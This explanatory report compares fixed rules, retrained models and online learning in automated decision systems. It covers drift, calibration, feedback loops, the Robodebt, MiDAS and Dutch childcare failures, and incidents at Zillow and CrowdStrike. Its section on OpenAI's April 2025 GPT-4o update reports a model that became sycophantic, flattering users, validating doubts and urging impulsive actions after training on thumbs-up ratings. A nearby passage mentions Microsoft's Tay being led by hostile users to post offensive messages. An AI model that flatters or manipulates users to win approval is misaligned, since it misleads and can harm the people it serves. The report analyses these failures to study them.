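# Fixed rules and adaptation in deployed decision systems, and the limits placed on online learning

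## Fixed rules, retrained models and online learning

An automated decision system takes recorded facts about a case and returns a decision, or a recommendation for a person to act on. Benefits offices use such systems to choose whom to investigate, hospitals to raise alerts about patients, and shops to set prices. Designers can fix the system's rules, so that the same facts lead to the same result until someone changes them, or let the system change its behaviour as new cases come in. A fixed system goes wrong when conditions no longer match those its designers expected. A system that adapts can learn the wrong thing, partly because it often learns from outcomes that its own decisions have shaped.

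A hypothetical benefits office illustrates the differences. It pays housing support to low-income households, receives 10,000 claims a month, and has enough staff to review about 500 of them for errors in declared income.

### Four ways to choose claims for review

In a *fixed rule system*, the office applies conditions that people wrote and that change only when people rewrite them. For example, a condition might send a claim to review whenever declared income has fallen by more than €300 since the last declaration. A clerk could check the result by hand.

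A *locked model* replaces the written condition with a formula learned from data. The office fits a model to the records of past reviews to estimate the probability of error from a household's features (hours worked, recent moves, the size of the income change). Every claim that scores 15% or more goes to review. The model's parameters, the numerical weights on the features, stay the same after release. The *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use.

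Under *batch retraining*, the office replaces the model from time to time, say every January, with one trained on newer reviews. The model stays locked between replacements.

*Online learning* updates the system from each new case, or small group of cases, while it keeps making decisions. When a reviewer closes a file, the system uses the result to adjust its weights at once, so the same claim that would have scored 14% on Monday may score 16% on Thursday. But the system can't learn from a claim until its review closes. If a review takes three months, the system is learning today from claims it selected three months ago.

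In practice, offices mix these types. Cnaf (2026), France's national family benefits fund, describes local offices that select files both when an inconsistency is detected and when a statistical model assigns a high risk score. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) found in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that most medical applications still relied on static models that needed periodic updating.

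### What can change, and who authorises it

Parameters are only one of the things that can move. If the office lowers its threshold from 15% to 12%, more households face review although no weight in the model has changed, and two identical claims on either side of the date get different treatment. Locking the parameters therefore does not lock the decisions. (The FDA's definition is stricter and covers the model's configuration too.)

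Designers also choose the system's inputs. When Cnaf, the French fund, introduced a new model at the start of 2026, it excluded the variables it considered most sensitive or contestable and published the source code. Designers also choose the objective, which is what the system is meant to predict. A model trained to find overpayments will rank a household at the bottom if the office owes it money. Cnaf lists finding underpayments among the aims of its new model.

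| System | Parameters | Threshold, inputs, objective | How often | Who authorises a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule system | None; people write the conditions | People rewrite them | Irregularly, often after a change in the law | Legislators or senior officials |
| Locked model | Constant after release | Staff may move the threshold; new inputs or a new objective need a new model | Rarely | Managers, or the vendor |
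| Batch retraining | New with each version | Staff can revise all of them with each version | Monthly to yearly | Whoever signs off the new version |
| Online learning | Move after each case or small group | Usually set in advance | Continuously | Officials approve the updating procedure, not each update |

The table includes the vendor because a licence can forbid the buyer from recalibrating or retraining the model. Davis and colleagues note that hospitals had documented drift in such products locally and had to switch some off.

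The range of cases a model is applied to is also a setting, and it is easy to overlook. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Davis and colleagues followed a model that flags patients at risk of suicidal behaviour. In its first year, the hospital had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021, the hospital began applying the model to a much broader population, and the figure rose to 136. In the original population, it stayed near its earlier level, at 22.

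Officials do not approve each update of an online learner, but the procedure they do approve can set fixed limits. The benefits office could let the weights change every day but keep the list of inputs, the objective and the 15% threshold fixed. It could also reserve 50 of the 500 monthly reviews for claims drawn at random, and restore last month's weights whenever the share of reviews that find an error drops below 5%. Medical regulation allows for such limits through the predetermined change control plan, which lists in advance the changes a manufacturer may make without a new submission.

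### Drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the cases a system meets or in how their features relate to outcomes. Write X for the features of a claim and Y for whether it contains an error. Then

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X),

where P(X) is the mix of claims and P(Y | X) is the chance of an error given the features. Either factor can move. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives the usual names: virtual drift for a change in P(X), real drift for a change in P(Y | X). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls the first of these covariate drift, with the example of a business whose customers' demographics shift.

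Suppose the office's model separates two kinds of household. In January, 9,500 claims come from households with steady wages, and 4% of those contain an error. Another 500 come from households with irregular hours, where the error rate is 20%. With the threshold at 15%, the office reviews those 500 claims and finds about 100 errors.

Suppose a large employer moves its staff to short contracts, and claims from irregular-hours households double to 1,000. Both error rates stay the same, so every probability the model produces is still right, but it now sends 1,000 claims to a team that can handle 500. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator, makes the same point about treatment thresholds. A model can still rank patients correctly while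 the number above the threshold changes.

The cases can also seem to change because the instrument has changed. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening model that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the model itself was unchanged.

A change in how features relate to outcomes does a different kind of damage. In this example, the mix of households stays as it was in January, but the office starts filling in income figures from employers' payroll records, and the error rate among irregular-hours households falls from 20% to 8%. The model still scores these households at 20%, but 500 reviews of them now find 40 errors instead of 100.

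France has used pre-filled income declarations nationwide since March 2025. Cnaf (2025) told its ethics committee that June that some targets of its checks would become obsolete. Checks look back over two years, so the files would contain both old and new declarations for some time. Cnaf (2025) therefore planned to run two models together from January 2026 to March 2027, one that accounts for pre-filling and one that does not, and to weight each model's score by the length of time it covers.

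Sources differ on whether that counts as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the word for unforeseeable change, which excludes hotter weather every summer and, strictly, a reform with a published start date. The FDA and Rotalinti and colleagues do not require the change to be unforeseeable. Rotalinti and colleagues also list a third type, target drift, which is a change in the overall rate of the outcome. In the benefits office, that rate starts at 4.8%, rises to 5.6% when the mix changes and falls to 4.2% when the link changes. Because the rate depends on both the mix and the link, the office cannot tell from a change in the rate alone which of them has changed.

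### Discrimination and calibration

Two measures describe how well a model's scores hold up, and drift can spoil one while leaving the other intact.

*Discrimination*, in the statistical sense, is how well a model ranks higher-risk cases above lower-risk ones. For example, suppose a model scores five claims for risk of error. The two that contain errors score 60% and 30%, and the three correct ones score 40%, 20% and 10%. Pairing each faulty claim with each correct one gives six pairs, and the faulty claim has the higher score in five of them. The discrimination is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

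*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If the office's scores are calibrated, about 20 of every 100 claims scored 20% should contain errors. Halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so discrimination would stay at 0.83, but claims scored 10% would then contain errors about 20% of the time.

After the payroll reform, irregular-hours households still make more errors than the others, 8% against 4%, so the ranking is still correct, but their 20% score is far too high. If their rate had dropped to 2%, the ranking would have been wrong too. The office needs only a correct ranking if it always reviews the 500 highest-scoring claims, but it also needs accurate probabilities if it uses a fixed cut-off of 15%.

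### Feedback loops

In a *feedback loop*, a system's decisions change the data it later learns from. The office finds errors only in the claims it reviews, which is enough to start such a loop.

Two districts might have the same true error rate, 10%, while an early version of the model happens to select 90 claims for review in the north and 10 in the south. A learner that compares districts by the number of errors found would count about nine in the north and one in the south, and rate the north nine times as bad. Dividing by the number of reviews corrects for this, but the southern estimate still rests on only ten reviews. The chance that those ten find no error is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%. If that happens, and the learner treats the estimate of zero as exact, it stops selecting southern claims, so no later review can correct the estimate. The office's fixed limits include 50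 random reviews for this reason.

A decision can also change the outcome. Households that have been reviewed may fill in the next form more carefully, and a model trained on those forms will score the households as if they would have been low-risk without the review. Rotalinti and colleagues give a medical example. When a model warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors treat early, and the treatment changes the patient's measurements, the tests doctors order and how both relate to the diagnosis.

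Batch retraining can produce the same feedback loop, but more slowly. A locked model does not create a loop while it stays in place, but one begins when the office trains a successor on the reviews that the locked model selected.

### Reasons to fix a rule, and reasons to change it

The traditional argument for a fixed rule is that it is predictable, so people can find out where they stand. Another is that it treats people equally, since two households with the same facts get the same answer whether they apply in March or October. Fixed rules are also easier to audit and to appeal against. An appeal panel reviewing the €300 condition needs one line of text and one declaration. To reconstruct an online learner's decision, the panel needs the exact weights at the time, and to explain those weights it needs the sequence of cases that produced them.

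A rule that applies one criterion to everyone can still be unfair, because it can repeatedly burden the same people. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), by France's independent rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, criticises the over-targeting of some groups and calls the justification for the resulting differences in treatment approximate.

There is also an economic argument for fixed rules. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content a judge or official settles afterwards, case by case. Rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply and more for people to interpret when they decide how to act. Kaplow (1997) restates the argument in *General Characteristics of Rules* and concludes that rules tend to be better where similar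 cases are frequent, because a rule is written once but reduces costs in each case.

If a rule costs F more to write than a standard and saves s on each case, it pays for itself once the number of cases exceeds F/s. Suppose the office spends €60,000 on studying and drafting a condition that cuts the cost of sorting a claim from €35 to €5. The condition pays for itself after 2,000 claims, which is about six days' intake. A condition for households that live on boats, with the same drafting cost and saving per claim but only 20 claims a year, would take 100 years.

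Part of Kaplow's argument does not apply to the office. He is mainly concerned with laws that guide conduct, but a rule for picking claims to review is not meant to guide claimants, and offices often keep it secret. Kaplow observes that where the law aims to constrain fraud, precise rules set in advance can make evasion easier. He also says that decisions about eligibility for benefits need a modified analysis, although deciding a whole class of cases at once is still an advantage.

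Drift weakens the argument further because it shortens the rule's life, which reduces n, the number of cases the rule covers. If the office wrote a €60,000 condition for its 500 irregular-hours claims a month and had to rewrite it every quarter, each version would cover 1,500 claims and never reach 2,000. The inequality also leaves out the wrong decisions made after circumstances change and before someone rewrites the rule. After the payroll reform, the number of households that go through a review that finds nothing rises from 400 to 460 a month and stays there until somebody notices.

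Kaplow allows for revision, noting that tax codes are both precise and often amended. He argues that the prospect of change reduces the benefit of a rule but doesn't remove it. He adds that commissioning a study is usually better than waiting for cases to arise. That is sound advice for the office too, because its reviews mostly cover claims that its current method already flags as suspicious.

The argument for adaptation is that a system that updates can reduce that lag and correct errors its makers built in. How often it must update depends on how fast conditions change. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest a timescale of five to ten years for gradual drift and days or weeks for abrupt drift. Yearly retraining can follow gradual drift but will miss most abrupt drift. Online learning could in principle follow both. Its theorists measure success by regret, which is how much less reward a learner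 earns than a reference such as the best fixed choice in hindsight. But Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, warn that continuous learners need their own scrutiny in case an errant trend leads them to update in the wrong direction.

Davis and colleagues also describe ways to keep a model current without letting it learn continuously. Staff can watch for planned changes, such as a new coding standard, and adjust the model beforehand. They can monitor its accuracy and retrain it when accuracy drops. Or they can wait for users to complain, which Davis and colleagues say has long been the default. A fair comparison therefore tests an online learner against a fixed system that staff maintain, as well as against one left unattended.

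Evidence on these questions can conflict even when each piece is sound. Official inquiries and incident reports follow failures, so they show how things go wrong but little about how often. A study of stored records can track a model's accuracy for years, but if the model was in use, its decisions affected those records. Proofs and simulations give exact answers that hold only under their chosen assumptions. Live trials test systems under real conditions, though usually in one setting and over a short period. Files from regulators and organisations record what was permitted, which may differ from what worked.

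## Official inquiries into fixed rules that failed

An official inquiry can demand internal documents and question the people who wrote them, so it can establish how a rule affected a case and who knew about it at the time. The Australian, American and Dutch cases below are evidence about why a rule can stay in place for years after people have pointed out the error. They cannot show how often fixed rules fail, because inquiries follow failures.

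### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery programme known as Robodebt. Its software compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earn in each fortnight, but employers only had to give the tax office a total for a longer period, often the whole year. To get fortnightly figures, the department divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called *income averaging*.

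Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She claims benefits only in the fortnights without work and correctly reports zero income for them. The averaged figures show A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit formula. A simplified version might pay A$600 a fortnight and fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, so that for incomes y between A$200 and A$1,400 the benefit is

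B(y) = 600 − 0.5 × (y − 200).

With no income, she was entitled to the A$600 she received. At A$1,000, she would have been entitled to only A$200. Averaging therefore gives a debt of A$400 × 13 = A$5,200, and the department's 10% penalty raises it to A$5,720, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights she worked, but this does not reduce the calculated debt because the software looked only for overpayments.

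Income averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings over the whole period. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the department's data for the public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Averaging is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Whiteford gave the same warning in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

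The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated the programme after a change of government. According to its overview, which the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the data matching predated Robodebt. For years the department had compared its records with the tax office's and picked about 20,000 files a year for manual review. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if the difference remained, asked the employer for detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the mismatch was enough to establish a debt unless the person disproved it.

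Many people could not supply the earnings details the department asked for, which went back up to five years, because its own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that recipients would respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact at all. In September 2016, the department nevertheless went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of people it had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts calculated by averaging, 76% of everyone the online system had processed.

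The Commission's overview also sets out the warnings that officials received.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, doubt that averaging is consistent with the law | Officials tell ministers that the law must change, but the later Cabinet proposal omits averaging and says that no legislation is needed |
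| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, writes to the minister about false debts | Ministers defend the programme in the media |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman asks whether averaging is lawful | Officials supply new legal advice and an untrue account of the old advice; the Ombudsman reports that the rules reflect the law |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible | The department never asks for a final version |
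| March 2019 | Government lawyers say that averaging cannot prove the debt of a woman who has sued | The department recalculates her debt at zero and seeks the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General says that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The minister ends debts based solely on averaging on 19 November |

The programme thus ran for more than four years, and for almost three after the public complaints began.

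Official bodies have disagreed more about intent than about the order of events. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including an official who, the Royal Commission had found, knowingly took part in misleading the Ombudsman. It referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

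In the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. The government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It announced refunds in 2020 and then paid A$112 million under a first settlement. In June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement worth up to A$548.5 million, after documents published by the Royal Commission had strengthened the case that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was.

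Of that sum, A$475 million is for compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. Most people who repaid a false debt can take a fixed A$1,750, and those who repaid nothing can take A$1,000 if they show a loss. Either group can ask for an individual assessment instead. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028, more than eight years after the programme ended.

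### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to find fraud and operate without human oversight.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how Michigan's software for detecting unemployment fraud worked, based on claims the court had to accept as true at that stage of the case. When an employer's records did not match a claimant's, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, the software issued a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

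The claimants also said that the software spread an employer's quarterly wage total over the weeks of the quarter, so a person who had worked for only some of those weeks appeared to have hidden earnings in the others. The arithmetic is the same as in Robodebt, but an accusation of fraud is more serious than one of overpayment, which can be an honest mistake. Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire is evidence of intent.

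From late 2013 to mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. A state review of some of these cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The 93% figure applies only to cases in which the computer made the determination, not to all 53,633 (Associated Press, 2017).

Robert Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reported the results of a fuller review. The decision was wrong in 85% of the 40,195 cases that the software decided alone and in 44% of the 22,589 cases in which staff played some part. The gap suggests that human involvement helped, but the two groups of cases may have differed from the start, and 44% is still a very high error rate for findings of fraud.

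MiDAS issued fraud findings automatically for about two years. Claimants sued in 2015, the state agreed to reforms in 2017, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate class action. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) kept MiDAS. In its response to a later audit, the agency wrote that it had programmed the system to allow payments on ordinary claims to be stopped when the agency received conflicting information about a material fact (UIA, 2023). The agency also blamed the ageing computer system for many of its difficulties. Bridge Michigan reported that the state had chosen Deloitte to build a replacement for $78 million.

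### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used both a strict rule and a statistical model. It paid parents an advance towards childcare, and parents had to pay a share of the cost. Under the rule, if a parent could not prove that they had paid their whole share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 90% of it. A parent receives €9,000 and owes the remaining €1,000, but can prove payment of only €900. Under a proportional rule, the authority would recognise €9,900 of costs, set the benefit at €8,910 and reclaim €90. Under the rule it used, it reclaimed the full €9,000.

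The Dutch parliamentary report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) blamed parliament, the tax authority and the courts. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, had for years accepted that the authority could demand full repayment. In October 2019, it ruled that the authority could reclaim a smaller amount, although parliament had not changed the relevant law. The rigidity therefore came partly from how officials and judges read the law.

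*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a risk model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to score applications for childcare benefits. An official checked the applications with the highest scores but was not told why they scored high. One input was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory. Amnesty calls the model self-learning, which could mean either batch retraining or online learning.

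The model's main harm was to make people without Dutch nationality more likely to face a check. The repayment rule determined how much a family lost if it failed a check. A family could suffer from the rule without being flagged by the model. Investigators stopped the benefits of several hundred parents because they used one childminding agency, and the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of them in a 2017 report. With a proportional rule, a family that the model had wrongly flagged would still have faced an intrusive check, but a missing €100 would have cost it €90.

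The victims cannot be divided neatly between the two. The government compensates parents for both biased treatment and harsh rules, but biased treatment includes investigations that staff ran themselves. By early 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied for recognition and the government had accepted roughly 40,000 of them, each entitled to at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

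### Was rigidity the cause?

The Royal Commission called Robodebt's automation "extremely rigid" in a passage that iTnews quotes in *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Once officials had coded the rules, the rules would stay in place until people changed them, as in any fixed rule system, including one that simply sends mismatched files to an officer for review. Rigidity alone therefore cannot explain why Robodebt did so much more harm than the data matching before it.

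A rival explanation for Robodebt's failure is that its averaging rule was unlawful from the start. When lawyers first raised the problem in 2014, the law already required the use of actual fortnightly income and casual workers already had uneven earnings, so there was no drift for a more adaptive system to follow. People also changed Robodebt several times but kept averaging throughout. The anti-corruption commission's account includes a pause in January 2017 for improvements, and the department later hired the consultancy PwC to help with other parts of the process.

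Reversing the burden of proof did more harm than the method of calculation. Income averaging is a poor way to calculate a debt, but a false alarm does far less harm if an officer then has to ask the employer for pay records. In Australia and Michigan, the agency treated a failure to reply as confirmation, even though many people had never seen the letter. In the Netherlands, parents could lose a whole year's benefit over a gap in their paperwork.

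The burden of proof would also have affected what an adaptive system learned. Suppose the department had trained a model on its own records of established debts. The casual worker who never saw her letter would appear there as a confirmed overpayment of A$5,200. A model trained on thousands of such cases would learn that averaging finds real debts, and would flag more people like her. An adaptive system needs some independent evidence of which debts are real, such as employers' pay records for a random sample of cases.

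The removal of staff is a weaker explanation on its own. The government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package in which Robodebt was the largest item, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. But in a manual version in 2015, the department also relied on the tax data when people did not respond. When the online system failed, the department brought in many temporary workers to handle enquiries, and averaging continued. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed the flagged applications themselves. Human review corrects a rule only if reviewers have the information to spot an error and the authority to depart from the rule.

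Appeals could have supplied independent evidence. Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside some Robodebts because averaging could not prove that a debt existed. After each ruling, the department looked for other evidence in that case but kept using averaging for everyone else. If it disagreed with a ruling, it could have appealed to the tribunal's higher level. Pro Bono Australia, citing the Guardian, counts 76 other cases in which the tribunal rejected the calculations and the government did not appeal.

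First-level rulings were not public, but higher-level ones were. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Royal Commission's finding that, by not appealing, the government avoided bad publicity over the number of rulings against it. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found the ineffectiveness of institutional checks, including the tribunal and the Ombudsman, disheartening.

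Appeals can correct only some errors, even when an agency takes them seriously. People appeal only if they understand the decision and have the confidence to challenge it, and Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that there were few errors. Appeals also depend on the court. Before October 2019, Dutch judges upheld the full repayment rule when parents challenged it.

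The case for blaming rigidity is strongest in the Netherlands. Officials and courts believed the rule was lawful, and it worked as they thought it should, reclaiming the full amount regardless of the size of the error. Discretion to reclaim a proportionate amount would have prevented most of the financial harm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, discretion would have helped only if officers had used it to stop averaging income for people with irregular earnings. Rigidity still increased the scale of the failure, because software applied the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people.

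Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address how individual errors relate to the general rule. The commission proposed that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials, that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings, and that a public body audit automated decisions. Terry Carney, a legal scholar and former tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then better protect individual rights but do little about the deeper structural causes of such failures. Better appeals help only if somebody acts on the results, and explaining why organisations keep a rule after learning that it is wrong is a task for organisational research.

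## Incident reports on learning systems and updates that failed

When a commercial system fails, the fullest public account usually comes from the company that ran it rather than from an official inquiry. The company has the logs and knows what it tested, but it chooses what to publish. Regulators' files are a partial check, since US rules require a company that recalls vehicle software to describe the defect and give a dated history.

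The main incidents below have three kinds of cause. A system that learns can learn from a signal that does not measure what its makers want. The other two causes can also affect systems that do not learn. The environment can change in a way that neither the system nor its operators adjust to, or the operator can send a faulty change to everyone before noticing the fault.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

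On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

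OpenAI produced the April update by batch retraining, not online learning. During training, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

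A made-up example illustrates how that can happen. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.4w  
flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w.

Training favours the flattering reply once w exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29). Suppose w starts at 0.15 and engineers propose two changes that each raise it by 0.1. Either change alone brings w to 0.25, so training still favours the honest reply, but both together bring it to 0.35, and training favours the flattering one. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have contributed to the problem.

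The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use stored test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the training had just used the same kind of ratings as a reward. A model trained to get good ratings will tend to get them in the trial too, so the result was weak evidence that the replies were better for users.

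The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The quantitative results were favourable and the testers' unease was vague. OpenAI's managers released the model because trial users had liked it, a decision the company later called wrong.

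By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm. It started restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and would announce even subtle changes. In its first statement, it said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when collecting feedback. OpenAI made both these plans and its diagnosis within days of the failure. It reported no experiment retraining the model without the ratings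 signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown.

In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, expecting it to improve through conversation. It became an early example of hostile users corrupting a system. According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built in filters and stress-tested the bot, but within 24 hours a coordinated attack led Tay to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Removing every hostile user would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because sincere ratings can also favour agreeable replies. Companies that continuously train products on user responses face the same difficulty.

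### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, bought houses directly from owners through its Zillow Offers programme, renovated them and resold them. To decide what to pay, it had to forecast each house's resale price.

In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced it would close its home-buying programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. Chief executive Rich Barton said the "unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

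Zillow also said it lacked the capacity to renovate and resell houses fast enough, which had pushed some sales into the next quarter. It had given the same reason in October, when it stopped signing new contracts, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021).

Buying quickly made any forecasting error more expensive. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The company can fully check a price forecast only when it sells the house. If it buys 3,200 homes a month and each takes four months to resell, it will have bought almost 13,000 before it sells the first. Other sales in the neighbourhood give earlier clues, but a renovation backlog delays the company's own sales.

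Investors suing Zillow give a different account of the cause. Their class action, *Jaeger v Zillow*, concerns what the company told shareholders, and a court order, *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), summarises their allegations. They say Zillow at first based its offers on an algorithm and the judgement of pricing analysts. By early 2021, they allege, it was falling behind its competitors and had a public target of 5,000 purchases a month, so it launched "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster and introduced systematic "overlays" on its prices.

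In Kessler Topaz's *Zillow amended complaint*, investors allege that managers decided the model was pricing homes too low for the market and added the overlays to raise volume. The investors blame the overlays for Zillow's overpayments. No court has yet decided whether they are right. In December 2022, a judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial for September 2027.

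The two explanations are compatible, and the size of the loss does not settle which mattered more. Suppose each forecast is typically off by 10%, but the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. Across 9,680 homes, the average error is then only about

10% / √9,680 ≈ 0.1%.

Errors like these mostly cancel out, unlike errors that push every price the same way. Zillow hoped to sell its remaining 7,000 or so homes for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. At that price, paying 5% too much for every house in the quarter would cost about $194 million. An unexpected slowdown in the whole market or an overlay that adds 5% to every bid could cause such an error. In its announcement, Zillow points to a changed environment, while the investors point to people overriding the model.

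### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of an attack. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The first kind, new versions of the program, goes to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind, called Rapid Response Content, contains patterns that staff write so that the program can recognise new kinds of attack. At the time, CrowdStrike did not release these updates in stages. CrowdStrike describes the patterns as separate from its machine-learning models, so this part of the product is closer to a fixed rule system that staff rewrite often.

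At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rapid update that crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for one type of pattern listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the program never read a 21st value. One of the new patterns required a specific value there, so the program tried to read it, read beyond the end of the list, and crashed the operating system.

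The mismatch had existed since February, and several checks had failed to detect it. Automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March also passed. CrowdStrike then released four patterns of this type in March and April without trouble. On the day of the failure, a program that validates new content approved the faulty pattern because it was also designed on the assumption that 21 values would arrive. The earlier successes gave staff confidence in the update, but none of them had tested the 21st field.

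CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many others had already crashed. The company reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the release.

CrowdStrike's repairs included a check on the number of fields, a safeguard against reading past the end of the list, and tests with a specific value in every field. The company also gave customers more control over when they receive rapid updates. By 6 August, its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) listed the extra release stages for these updates as complete.

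### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

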